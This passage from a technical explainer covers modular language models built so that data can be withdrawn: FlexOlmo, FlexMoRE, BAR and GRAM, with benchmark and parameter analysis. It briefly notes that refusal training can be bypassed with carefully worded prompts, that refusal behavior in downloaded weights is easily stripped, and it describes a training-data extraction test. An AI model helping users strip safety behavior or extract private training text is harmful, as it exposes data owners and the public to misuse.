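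Mixing the sources before the models are joined can also improve performance. In the experiments of *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026), models trained on a single domain merged badly, and gains in one domain came at the expense of another. Models trained on mixtures performed well in both domains over a wide range of merging weights. A developer who cared only about the final scores would therefore train each copy on several sources, and could no longer remove a source by dropping one copy.

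### Nexus: adding an expert later

A developer who adds an expert to BTX has to retrain the router, which divides tokens among the experts. *Nexus* (Gritsch, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a router that can use a description of the new data. An existing embedding model turns text from each domain into a vector dᵢ that represents its content. A small trained network P converts this into a vector for the expert, eᵢ = P(dᵢ), and the expert's score for a token x is the dot product x · eᵢ. The router sends each token to the expert with the highest score, and the seed model's feedforward network also processes every token.

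For a new domain, P calculates an expert vector without first being retrained. The developer appends the new feedforward network and folds the new copy's other parameters into the shared ones:

new shared weights = (1 − λ) × old shared weights + λ × new copy's weights, with λ = 1/(n + 1)

With four existing experts, the new copy contributes one fifth. The extended model then trains on up to a billion tokens, half of them from the new domain.

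Gritsch and colleagues tested this by adding a code expert to a Nexus model built from a 2.8-billion-parameter seed. After a billion tokens of training, Nexus scored 18.8% higher on code than a similar model whose ordinary router had to be retrained from scratch. The new expert received 69% of code tokens. The gain was modest in absolute terms, because earlier training without code had lowered the model's code score and the new expert only brought it back to the seed's level.

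The original experts also kept much of their specialization. About 70% of Wikipedia tokens went to the Wikipedia expert, but only 41% of tokens from C4, a broad collection of web pages, went to the C4 expert. The researchers attribute the lower figure partly to load balancing, because C4 made up a large share of the training text. In a smaller model, sampling equally from every domain raised the share of C4 tokens sent to the C4 expert from 28% to 71%.

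Gritsch and colleagues write that developers can add or remove experts, but they tested only adding one. If a developer deleted the code expert, its one-fifth contribution to the shared weights would remain, as would the effects of the final training on code. An expert added later to DEMix can be removed without leaving such effects, because all other weights stay frozen while it trains.

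## FlexOlmo: experts trained by the owners of the data

In DEMix, a developer could add an expert to an already trained model by training it while all other weights stayed frozen, so deleting the expert later removed everything the model had learned from its data. FlexOlmo trains all its private experts this way. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, and several universities released it in July 2025. They wanted to train language models on data that the owners can't hand over, such as hospital records or a bank's files. Each owner trains an expert on its own computers and shares only the finished weights.

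Federated learning, an older approach to this problem, has the owners train one model together without exchanging their data. They have to exchange updates throughout training, which is expensive, and the resulting model tends to perform worse. FlexOlmo's owners can train at different times, so a second owner could join a year after the first.

Shi and colleagues set two requirements for the design. Training must not require anyone to have access to all the data, and removing an expert must completely remove the data it was trained on.

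### Training beside a frozen public expert

1. The developer trains a public model on 1 trillion tokens of general web text. It is a dense model with 7 billion parameters in 32 layers, and its training took 512 H100 GPUs three days.
2. Each owner takes a copy of this model and turns it into an MoE model with two experts per layer. Both experts start as copies of the public model's feedforward network.
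3. The owner freezes one of the two, the public expert, along with the attention layers and all other shared parameters. The other expert then trains on 50 billion tokens of the owner's text, together with its part of the router.
4. The developer collects the owners' experts and puts them side by side in one model, with a single public expert.

The frozen parts keep the experts compatible. When Shi and colleagues continued training a separate copy of the model on each source, the copies diverged too much to merge well. In FlexOlmo, each private expert trains with the same attention layers and the same public expert, so it learns to complement them. Private experts that have never run together have at least learned to work with the same public expert.

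In an experiment with four sources, the merged model's average score on a set of benchmarks was 46.7 with the coordinated training and 38.8 without it, only about two points above the public model's 36.9.

### A router assembled from rows

An ordinary router trains on all the data together, which FlexOlmo's owners can't do. FlexOlmo instead trains each expert's row of the router matrix separately. For a token vector x, expert i gets the score

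sᵢ = rᵢ · x

where rᵢ is that expert's row. Both have 4,096 numbers. Each owner trains its own row while the public expert's row stays frozen. At merging, the developer stacks the rows into a complete router.

An owner's row starts as the average of the vectors that GritLM-7B, an existing embedding model, produces from 1,000 of the owner's documents. When Shi and colleagues started from random rows instead, the trained rows became very similar to one another, which made merging harder. Using the public model's internal vectors in place of GritLM's lowered the average score from 46.7 to 43.5 and halved the coding score.

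A weakness of separate training is that each owner's row learns only to distinguish that owner's text from public text, and many different rows could do this. For example, a mathematics row that responded to any text full of symbols would work well in the owner's training, but after merging it would also send computer code to the mathematics expert.

To counter this, Shi and colleagues add a negative number bᵢ, the bias, to each private expert's score. The router prefers a private expert to the public one only if

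rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x

With the bias, the private expert's score has to be higher by a margin, so the expert trains on a narrower selection of tokens that are more typical of its source. The bias raised the average from 45.8 to 46.7, a small gain that could be due to chance, since the test has only 100 questions per subtask.

### One token, before and after a removal

As in other MoE layers, the output is a weighted sum over the top k experts:

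y = Σ softmax(s)ᵢ Mᵢ(x)

Here Mᵢ is expert i's feedforward network. By default, the released FlexOlmo model doesn't rescale the chosen experts' weights to add up to one.

In this example, a layer has one public expert and three private ones, and each token uses two experts. Vectors have only two numbers and every bias is −0.5, which keeps the arithmetic short. A token from a news story has the vector (1, 2).

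| Expert | Row | Score, including bias | Weight | Weight without the news expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | (0.6, 0.7) | 2.0 | 0.266 | 0.654 |
| News | (0.5, 1.4) | 2.8 | 0.593 | – |
| Academic | (1.0, 0.3) | 1.1 | 0.108 | 0.266 |
| Mathematics | (1.2, −0.4) | −0.1 | 0.033 | 0.080 |

The news expert's score is 0.5 × 1 + 1.4 × 2 − 0.5 = 2.8. The layer's output is 0.593 times the news expert's result plus 0.266 times the public expert's.

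To remove the news source, the developer deletes the news expert and its row. The output becomes 0.654 times the public expert's result plus 0.266 times the academic expert's. The other rows and experts do not change, and the weights differ only because the softmax now has three terms instead of four. The layer must still use two experts, so the academic expert takes the news expert's place even though it scores well below the public expert.

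### Why deletion is exact before any router tuning

Suppose a newspaper contributes an expert trained on its archive and later withdraws it. The public expert, the attention layers and the embeddings were trained before the newspaper took part. The other owners trained their experts and router rows on their own text, alongside only the public model. So none of the remaining parameters were trained on the archive.

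Unlike a source removed from DEMix, the archive also had no indirect influence on the rest of the model, because its expert never ran while anyone was training another part.

After the deletion, the weights are identical to those of a merged model in which the newspaper never took part. The developer therefore already has the retrained reference, which is usually harder to obtain.

Shi and colleagues call this a guarantee but offer no mathematical proof, and they state in the conference version's checklist that the paper contains no formal results. The argument hardly needs a proof, but it depends on the archive's text being absent from the public training set and from the other owners' data.

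FlexOlmo's news data shows how hard it is to keep a source's text out of the public training data. The researchers ran a classifier over a large collection of web pages, put the pages it labelled as news articles into the news set and left the rest in the public set. Articles that the classifier missed, and web pages that quoted or summarized the news, could therefore have ended up in the public expert's training data.

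### What router tuning does to the guarantee

The merged router has not been trained to choose between two private experts, so Shi and colleagues describe an optional extra step in which they tune all the router's rows together on public text that resembles each owner's data.

Each owner finds this proxy data with a small classifier of 22 million parameters, trained to tell 250,000 of the owner's documents from 250,000 public ones. Its accuracy quickly exceeded 95% on every source. The owner then picks the public documents that the classifier rates most likely to be the owner's. The proxy set is far less than 1% the size of the closed data, too small to train an expert but large enough to help the router. The tuning uses 5 billion tokens in total from the proxy sets and the general public data.

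The tuning uses no private documents, but the private data still affects it in two ways. The classifier learned from the archive, so the archive influenced which public documents the router trained on. The archive's expert also ran during the tuning, and its output affected the corrections to every row. If the newspaper later withdraws, the other rows keep the results of that tuning.

Whether removal is still exact depends on the definition. It is exact if the only requirement is that the archive's documents never directly updated any remaining parameter. It doesn't meet the stricter definition that Yoon and colleagues use, in which the result must match training without the archive, because the developer would then have tuned the router on a different mix of documents and with one fewer expert.

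The remaining influence is probably small. With eight experts, the router has 8 × 4,096 × 32 weights, about a million of the model's 37 billion. These weights could hardly store many articles, though they might reveal something about what kind of text the archive contained. The proxy set could reveal this more directly to anyone who receives it.

A developer can make removal exact again by keeping a copy of the untuned rows. When an owner leaves, the developer repeats the tuning from that copy without the owner's expert or proxy set. The tuning takes 5 billion tokens, a tenth of what one expert trains on.

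Tuning a router is less practical if users can choose which sources are active, which is another of FlexOlmo's intended uses. Seven private sources have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations. Tuning a router for each would take 640 billion tokens, nearly two-thirds of the number used to train the public model.

### How much performance separate training gives up

Shi and colleagues simulated the private sources with seven datasets that they assembled themselves, which contained news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. They also trained all the experts themselves, and no hospital or newspaper took part in the experiments.

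At least one of the datasets is unlike what a real owner would be likely to supply, which might be much messier. To build the Reddit set, the researchers searched for forums relevant to MMLU's exam questions, kept 151, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the posts as exam questions. Training on the rewritten posts gave an MMLU score of 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the original posts.

The first comparison used public text and three private sources: mathematics, code and educational texts. The unrestricted MoE models in the table started from the same public model but trained on all the data together. Scores are percentages, and the last column averages eight categories of tests.

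| Model | Mathematics | Code | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 1.0 | 57.0 | 36.9 |
| Model trained further on mathematics alone | 50.4 | 18.1 | 51.1 | 42.5 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 21.2 | 22.3 | 59.6 | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without coordinated training | 19.3 | 10.3 | 55.5 | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 51.5 | 18.2 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 50.7 | 17.3 | 59.9 | 47.8 |
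| Unrestricted MoE, equal compute | 49.4 | 22.2 | 57.8 | 46.3 |
| Unrestricted MoE, equal data | 53.4 | 27.0 | 63.1 | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo beat Branch-Train-Merge (BTM) by 4.4 points on average, but most of this lead came from mathematics, where its 29.5-point advantage added 3.7 points to the average. BTM did better on coding. The version of Branch-Train-MiX in this comparison averaged only 40.0, but Shi and colleagues had to restrict its joint training to public text, which removes much of what makes the method work.

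The comparison with unrestricted training better shows how much performance is lost by keeping sources apart. With the same training compute, the unrestricted model scored 1.5 points lower than FlexOlmo, probably because it trained on half as much data. When it trained on all the data, using about twice the compute, it scored 3.7 points higher. So a developer who holds all the data and has compute to spare would get a better model by mixing the sources. With a fixed amount of compute, keeping them separate seems to reduce performance little or not at all at this scale.

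These figures don't show what would happen if a model were separated by source from the beginning. All the models in the table first trained on a trillion tokens of public text, from which they presumably learned most of their general language ability.

With all seven private sources, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 over a wider set of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for BTM. Shi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model. Their overall averages imply a smaller improvement of about 24% with eight sources and 30% with four.

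Further training on news alone lowered the public model's MMLU score from 55.9 to 36.4, because the model lost general knowledge. The merged FlexOlmo model scored 60.4 because it still included the public expert.

Shi and colleagues then applied the method to a stronger base, an unfinished version of Ai2's OLMo-2 7B trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it for another 50 billion tokens to make the public expert, and added experts for mathematics and code. The resulting model averaged 52.8, while the finished OLMo-2, which had used the same amount of training compute, averaged 49.8. But FlexOlmo ran all three experts for every token and needed 2.5 times as much compute to produce text. A larger dense model might have gained as much from that extra compute, so the experiment doesn't show that separation itself improves performance.

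The method may also suit pretraining better than post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. *Train Separately, Merge Together* reports that freezing the shared layers made experts significantly worse in post-training.

### Conflicting scores for the untuned model

An expert can be removed exactly, without further training, only if the router has not been tuned. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, skipping the tuning lowered the average score by only about one point, from 47.8 to 46.7 with four sources and from 52.4 to 51.3 with eight.

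The reported scores for the model that Ai2 released are less consistent. This model has seven experts, because Ai2 did not release the one for educational texts. On the page for Ai2's *Flex-public-7B-1T*, the merged model averages 52.0 with tuning but only 39.3 without it, which is below the public model's own average of 42.4. On the project's code page, however, Shi and colleagues list 52.2 with tuning and 52.0 without it.

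An independent test helps to decide between them. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) evaluated the released experts without router tuning on six groups of general tests. The table compares their averages with those calculated from the other published scores for the same groups.

| Model | Where the scores come from | Average of six groups |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | Model page | 47.5 |
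| Eight experts, untuned | Original paper | 50.1 |
| Seven experts, untuned | Code page | 52.1 |
| Seven experts, untuned | Model page | 42.7 |
| Seven experts, untuned, two per token | Pirchert and colleagues | 44.7 |
| Seven experts, untuned, four per token | Pirchert and colleagues | 45.5 |
| Seven experts, untuned, all seven per token | Pirchert and colleagues | 41.3 |
| Seven experts, tuned | Model page | 51.9 |

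The independent results agree much better with the model page than with the code page. When all seven experts ran, the scores nearly matched the model page's in five of the six groups, so Ai2 may also have run all seven to get that page's scores. Using fewer experts improved the scores, but the average stayed below the public model's.

The released model seems to need router tuning, at least for general tasks. The original model may have been better because it had an eighth expert, but nobody outside the project can test it without that expert.

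The difficulty appears even before experts from different owners are combined. Pirchert and colleagues also tested the public expert with one private expert at a time, the same pairing as in training. Only the pair with the mathematics expert scored higher than the public model, with 47.8 against 47.5. The other five pairs scored between 42.2 and 45.3. These are general tests, so the experts could still be useful in their own subjects.

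A developer would therefore probably want to tune the router, and retune it whenever an owner withdraws. Withdrawal would still take much less compute than retraining the model, but it would no longer be as simple as deleting a file.

### Switching off the news expert

Shi and colleagues tested removal by switching off the news expert and rerunning the benchmarks. The score for writing news fell, and scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

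The news test measured writing quality more than knowledge. The model received the first 32 tokens of an article and continued it, and another language model graded the result for journalistic quality, coherence and fluency. The public model, which had trained on little news, scored 76.0 out of 100, and the full FlexOlmo model scored 80.7. Removing the news expert could therefore lower the score only slightly, unless the model became worse than the public one.

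A test of facts found only in the news articles would be more relevant to a publisher, because it would show how much of the archive's information the model could still supply from other sources. Deletion from an untuned model is exact, so any such information would have to come from the public data or another owner's text, and a relearning test would find no leftover weights from the archive.

Removing a source also doesn't necessarily remove the skill associated with it. In the eight-source experiment, the model trained further on mathematics alone scored 15.8 on coding, not far below the 21.0 of the model trained on code. The complete FlexOlmo model scored 17.2. If the owner of the code withdrew, much of FlexOlmo's ability to program might remain.

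### How much text a shared expert gives away

The owners keep their documents but share weights trained on them, and others may be able to recover some of the text from those weights. Shi and colleagues tested this on the mathematics source. For each of 10,000 documents, they gave the model the first 32 tokens and had it generate ten continuations of 256 tokens. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other.

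| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, with no training on this source | 0.1% |
| Dense model trained on the mathematics source | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |

To check that the attack worked, the researchers also tried it on a model trained for 100 passes over a small dataset, and extracted 60% of the documents.

The public model's 0.1% comes from documents whose openings make the rest predictable, so the rate after removal should be roughly the same. FlexOlmo's rate was 0.6 percentage points higher. For an archive of 10 million articles, that difference means that anyone who had the opening lines of every article could recover about 60,000 more articles from FlexOlmo than from the public model.

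FlexOlmo leaked less than the dense model, perhaps because the other experts also influence its output. This gives an owner limited protection, because anyone who receives the expert's weights can run them without the other private experts. The dense model's 1.6% may therefore be a better guide to the risk.

Shi and colleagues suggest that the mathematics results are probably an upper limit on memorization, because this source was the smallest and its expert went over the data three times. But their figures list 20.3 billion tokens of mathematics and only 9.9 billion of Reddit text. Training on 50 billion tokens would mean about five passes over the Reddit set. More repetition usually means more memorization, so the mathematics results may not be the upper limit.

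Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of private or sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy, which limits how much any one document can influence the weights and adds random noise to the updates. This gives a formal privacy guarantee but usually makes a model worse, and they did not test how much worse it would make an expert.

Withdrawal also depends on who holds the weights. Ai2 tells contributors that they can deactivate their data at any time. This works if one organization runs the model and honours the request. Once an expert can be downloaded, as the released ones can, the data owner can't delete other people's copies.

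### About 4.3 billion parameters for every owner

The full model has 37 billion parameters and eight experts. The original public model accounts for about 7 billion of them, so the seven private experts have about 30 billion, or 4.3 billion each. The released settings give the same figure. Each expert has three matrices of 4,096 × 11,008 weights in each of 32 layers:

3 × 4,096 × 11,008 × 32 ≈ 4.33 billion

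The shared parameters come to about 2.97 billion. With n private owners and one public expert, the total in billions is therefore

total ≈ 2.97 + 4.33 × (n + 1)

| Private owners | Total parameters | Active parameters, four experts per token |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 37.6 billion | 20.3 billion |
| 20 | 93.9 billion | 20.3 billion |
| 100 | 440 billion | 20.3 billion |

Adding owners increases the memory the model needs but not the compute per token. With 100 owners, the model would store 60 times as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter model it started from. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up 880 gigabytes, enough to fill about a dozen 80-gigabyte GPUs.

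Experts also grow with the base model. In FlexOlmo, each expert is 59% as large as the public model. If the same proportion held for a dense base model with 70 billion parameters, 100 private experts would bring the total to about 4.2 trillion, 1.5 times the size of Kimi K3. In *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), Ai2 describes full-size experts as workable for a handful of owners but hard to scale. This limit led the Danish team behind FlexMoRE to build smaller experts.

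A medium-sized organization could do the training. Training the public model on a trillion tokens took about 37,000 GPU-hours, so training on 50 billion tokens at the same rate would take about 1,800. Running a second expert alongside might raise this to nearly 3,000. One machine with eight of the same GPUs could finish in about ten to fifteen days.

But few owners have 50 billion tokens of text. A newspaper with a million articles of 1,000 tokens each has only one billion. Training its expert on 50 billion tokens would take 50 passes over the archive, which would make extraction much more likely. The expert would also have more than four parameters for every token in the archive. The newspaper could train for a shorter time, but Shi and colleagues did not test how useful such an expert would be.

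Several small owners could share an expert, but removing it would withdraw all their data. If only one owner left, the others would need to train a replacement without that owner's text.

### The text that nobody can withdraw

FlexOlmo's exact removal doesn't extend to the public model. Every private expert starts as a copy of the public model's feedforward network and trains beside it, using the public model's attention layers. If someone wants their work removed from the public data, the developer has to retrain the public model without it. All the data owners then have to train their experts again, because the old experts still contain what the first public model learned.

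In the eight-source experiment, the public model was trained on 1 trillion of the roughly 1.35 trillion training tokens. The full model had seven removable experts, but about three-quarters of its training was on text that nobody could withdraw.

Shi and colleagues treat this text as free to use without restrictions. It comes from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and many owners of those pages never agreed to their use for training. If the law lets them demand removal, the developer could either keep disputed text out of the public model from the start or give more of the web its own experts. The first option would leave less data for the part of the model on which every expert depends. The second would add experts with 4.3 billion parameters each.

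## FlexMoRE and BAR: smaller experts, and experts kept apart through post-training

FlexOlmo's private experts have about 4.3 billion parameters each, which is too many for a model with hundreds of data owners. Its training method also stops before post-training. Two projects from 2026 address these limits. FlexMoRE, from the University of Southern Denmark and the Danish company Ordbogen, makes the experts smaller. BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), from Ai2 and two American universities, keeps the experts separate during post-training.

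### Storing only the difference from the public expert

Every FlexOlmo expert began as a copy of the public expert, so Pirchert and colleagues store only how far it has moved since. For each weight matrix they calculate

Δ = W_private − W_public

and approximate Δ with a low-rank matrix. A matrix of rank 1 is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The column (2, 1, 3) and the row (1, 0, 2, 4) give a 3 × 4 matrix with twelve entries, but a computer only has to store the seven numbers it came from. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r such products, and a standard method called singular value decomposition finds the r products that together come closest to Δ. With the columns collected in a matrix B and the rows in a matrix A,

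W_private ≈ W_public + BA

Together, B and A form a LoRA adapter. Developers usually train such adapters on top of a frozen model, but Pirchert and colleagues extracted theirs from FlexOlmo's finished experts without any training. When the router picks an adapter, the layer runs the public expert with the adapter's correction added.

Each step up in rank adds one column and one row per matrix, or 4,096 + 11,008 = 15,104 numbers. Over the 96 matrices of a FlexOlmo expert, that comes to

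adapter size ≈ 1.45 million × r

The team tried every power of two from 1 to 16,384 as the adapter's rank. Only ranks up to 2,048 save space. At 4,096, the highest rank these matrices can have, the adapter would have 5.9 billion parameters, more than the expert it replaces.

A model with 100 private owners would have about 17 billion parameters in total with rank-64 adapters, compared with 440 billion with full experts. The adapters don't reduce the compute owners need for training, however, because each one in the study came from a full-size expert that Ai2's team had already trained. An owner could in principle train the adapter directly, but Pirchert and colleagues leave that to later work.

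### A better score than a weak baseline

The team compressed the six private experts that Ai2 released and tested each alongside the public expert on 120 tasks in six groups. The table gives the best rank for each expert.

| Expert | Best rank | Adapter's parameters | Score with full expert | Score with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 512 | 743 million | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| Creative writing | 16 | 23 million | 44.9 | 46.0 |
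| Mathematics | 2,048 | 2.97 billion | 47.8 | 47.2 |
| News | 64 | 93 million | 44.6 | 46.3 |
| Academic papers | 2,048 | 2.97 billion | 45.3 | 45.7 |
| Reddit | 512 | 743 million | 42.2 | 45.2 |

Five of the six experts did better after compression. FlexMoRE then combined all six adapters with the public expert, choosing each adapter's rank by its scores on nine multiple-choice tests. The combined model has 10.75 billion parameters, and the mathematics adapter accounts for 86% of the parameters added to the public model. With four experts running per token, the combined model scored 47.2, while the version with full-size experts, which has 33.27 billion parameters, scored 45.5.

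Pirchert and colleagues report a larger gain, 14%, with all seven experts running. That figure is doubtful because the published scores in five of the six test groups are identical to those for four experts, which looks like a copying error.

The full-size model is also a weak baseline, since without router tuning it does worse on these tests than the public model alone. The public model's 47.5 is slightly above the best FlexMoRE score, so a low-rank adapter may help mainly by bringing the model back toward the public expert. The news expert's result fits this explanation, because at rank 1 it keeps only 0.03% of the full expert's parameters but scored higher on the multiple-choice tests than any other adapter at any rank that saves space.

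The results show that compression does little harm to general ability. They don't measure how much of a source's own content survives compression, because none of the six groups tests news writing or programming, the subjects of two of the experts.

The same doubt applies to the team's finding that reasoning needs higher ranks than knowledge. The typical expert peaked at rank 4 on MMLU's exam questions, but between ranks 2,048 and 4,096 on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning problems. In the combined model with two experts running, each doubling of the rank raised the BBH score by about one point and lowered the score on a group of question-answering tests by 0.4 points.

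But the gain on BBH came largely from the mathematics expert, which improved by 1.1 points per doubling of rank. The code expert gained 0.3 points, and the news and creative-writing experts gained nothing. What a model learns from mathematics may be hard to compress, whatever the test. The knowledge tests cover general facts, many of which the public model had already learned. Preserving facts found only in a newspaper's archive would probably take a rank higher than 4.

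Removing an adapter is as exact as removing an expert from an untuned FlexOlmo model, because the adapter depends only on its owner's expert and the public expert. Compression may also make exact removal more practical, because the FlexMoRE model came close to the public model without the router tuning that FlexOlmo's released experts seemed to need.

The design allows one adapter to build on another instead of directly on the public expert. Deleting the lower adapter would then break the upper one, much as DEMix's COVID-19 expert depended on the medical papers. Pirchert and colleagues did not build such chains or run a removal test.

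### Danish Foundation Models and its closed data

FlexMoRE comes from Danish Foundation Models, a state-funded project to build open language models for Danish. The project's members include three universities and the Alexandra Institute, and Ordbogen has also had a key role, according to Lundgreen (2026) in *Denmark takes the lead in the race for small language models*. Ai2, which had no part in the research, says the project aims to let users download only the experts they need, such as those for a few languages and subjects, and run them on their own machines. Hospitals, public bodies and smaller companies could contribute experts without sharing their records.

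That has not happened yet. FlexMoRE's adapters come from FlexOlmo's experts, which were trained without data from any Danish institution. Shi and colleagues describe the restricted datasets behind those experts as "either real or realistic approximations".

The project has used real closed data in another model, Mimir, which Lundgreen calls the project's strongest result to date. *Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that DBC, which provides data to Danish libraries, and the online encyclopedia Lex.dk supplied text by agreement. The team turned book reviews and encyclopedia articles into tasks such as summarizing and answering questions, then trained a model with 1.78 billion parameters on these and 159 other datasets.

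Mimir has no separate experts. If Lex.dk withdrew, the influence of its articles would remain throughout the shared weights, and removing it exactly would require retraining the model without them. Retraining is practical for such a small model, since the first version took just under three weeks on eight GPUs. An audit found verbatim passages of 50 tokens or more from at most 0.015% of the training documents in any category. This low rate reduces the risk that Mimir will reproduce an article, but the model still learned from the articles.

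The suppliers were willing to hand over their text, which removed the main reason for training experts apart. The University of Southern Denmark's *Danish language model project enters a new phase* (2026) describes how researchers can store and work on datasets from libraries and media organizations on a national computing platform. Hospital records would be a better test of whether the project needs FlexMoRE.

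### Why freezing the shared layers failed

FlexOlmo's exact removal of experts depends on keeping the shared layers frozen. *Train Separately, Merge Together* found that experts learned badly when those layers also stayed frozen during post-training.

BAR starts from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model that has already been post-trained, and adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Each expert is trained beside a frozen "anchor" expert, which preserves the original model's feedforward networks, as FlexOlmo's public expert does.

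The tool-use expert had to learn to write calls to outside software, which use new special tokens. Each new token needs its own embedding and weights in the output layer, which turns the final vector into a probability for every token. If the embeddings and output layer are frozen, the model can't learn what a new token means or when to produce it. The expert trained with both frozen scored 20.3 on tool use, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no tool-use training. The expert trained with both unfrozen scored 46.4.

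A developer could perhaps avoid this failure by teaching the public model the new tokens before any owner starts training. Reinforcement learning is harder to accommodate. In this stage, the mathematics expert attempts problems and receives a reward when a program confirms that the answer is right. With the shared layers frozen, the reward clearly failed to rise. The researchers hypothesise that pretraining mostly adds knowledge, which feedforward networks can hold, while post-training changes behaviour and so has to change attention as well.

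BAR therefore unfreezes the shared parameters in steps.

| Stage | Experts that go through it | Shared parameters that train |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training on up to 50 billion tokens of domain text | Mathematics, code | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | All four | Embeddings and output layer |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code | All |

After training, the shared parameters are no longer identical across the four models. BAR averages the parameters that have diverged and places the four new feedforward networks beside the anchor. It then trains only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning examples, drawn from every domain.

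### How close BAR came to full retraining

The overall score in the next table averages seven categories. Two of them, knowledge and reasoning, changed little. Continued training means post-training the original model on all the new data. Retraining the dense models combined data from all the domains, either in post-training alone or from mid-training onward.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
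|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| Continued training | 45.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 | 38.8 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 36.4 |
| Retrained, post-training only | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Retrained from mid-training onward | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 |

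Full retraining beat BAR by only 1.4 points, and most of the gap came from code. BAR did better on safety, perhaps because later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code couldn't overwrite its safety training.

BAR's scores depend on a lot of extra computation. It ran all five experts for every token, or about 25 billion active parameters going by FlexOlmo's parameter counts, compared with 7 billion for the dense models. With only two experts running, its overall score fell to 38.8. BAR also scored ten points lower on chat than the original model, so the frozen anchor didn't fully preserve the original model's performance.

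The stronger argument for BAR is that a developer can update one domain's expert without retraining the others. Replacing the code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning raised the combined model's code score from 33.4 to 49.9. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 56.2. Neither change moved the score in any other category by more than two points. Adding four domains one at a time with BAR would take four rounds of domain training, whereas retraining everything each time would take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10.

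### What averaging does to exact removal

If the owner of the mathematics data withdraws, the developer can delete the mathematics expert and its row of the router, but this only approximately removes the data's influence. As in Branch-Train-MiX, the averaged layers don't change. If the averaging gives all four models equal weight, a quarter of every change to the attention layers from reinforcement learning on mathematics stays in the model, along with a quarter of the changes to the embeddings and output layer. The developer also trained the other experts' router rows with the mathematics expert present.

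A publisher's archive would probably enter at mid-training, while the shared layers are frozen. The archive could still affect those layers indirectly, because its expert keeps running when they train in later stages.

BAR makes this fairly easy to repair if the developer has kept the four separately trained models. The developer drops the mathematics model, averages the other three again and retrains the router on examples without mathematics. Since the experts never trained together, the result is the model that would have existed without the mathematics expert. The same repair takes far more work in Branch-Train-MiX, because the developer has to repeat the joint training.

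The BAR team built its model up one expert at a time and never deleted an expert from a finished model. The scores, read from the bottom row up, show what would happen if experts were removed and this repair were then applied.

| Experts added to the anchor | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| Mathematics, code | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
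| Mathematics, code, tool use | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| All four | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Removing the safety expert lowers the safety score by 19 points and leaves the other three scores roughly unchanged. Removing the tool-use expert next returns that score to about 20. Replacing the code expert was similar, since a new model took the old one's place in the merge.

These scores measure skills, so they can't show whether a model still retains information from particular documents. Nobody has measured how much of an expert's influence remains after the quicker method, deletion without averaging again. Outsiders could measure this because Ai2's *BAR* collection includes every two-expert model as well as the combined one. They could compare a model with one expert deleted against a properly rebuilt model, which would serve as the retrained reference.

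Neither method makes all of the training data removable. Fine-tuning on one domain alone badly damaged the experts' general abilities, so the team mixed the same general examples into the training of all four. If the owner of those examples withdrew them, every expert would need retraining. Withdrawing data used to train the original model, which included some mathematics and code, would also require retraining every expert.

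The general examples also explain why the safety score stays at 74.9 without a safety expert. The mathematics expert scored 43.2 on safety when the team fine-tuned it on mathematics alone, and 72.7 when they mixed in the general examples. Much of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests therefore came from data outside the safety module. Anyone who downloads the weights can easily remove the rest.

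## GRAM: removable modules for dual-use knowledge

Virology is an example of dual-use knowledge, which people can use for good or for harm. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests about viruses, but the knowledge stays in its weights, and a determined user may reach it with a carefully worded prompt. Leaving virology out of the training data is safer, but a vaccine laboratory can't use the resulting model for its work.

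GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) could let a developer turn on a model's virology knowledge for a vetted laboratory and turn it off for everyone else. Roland and colleagues, most of whom work at AE Studio, published the design in July 2026 with two co-authors from Anthropic. One developer holds all the data and trains the whole model in a single run, so each module covers a subject rather than one owner's data.

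### Choosing which weights learn

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique behind GRAM. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient (the weight changes calculated from a piece of text during training) by numbers that depend on the text, usually 0 or 1. A weight whose change is multiplied by 0 stays the same, but the model still uses it to make the prediction.

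A toy network has two blocks, one general and one for virology, each with a single weight. Its prediction is the sum of the two weights, and the correct prediction for a virology text is 1. Each training step raises the weights it updates by half the error.

| | General weight | Virology weight | Prediction | Prediction without the virology block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
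| After an ordinary step | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
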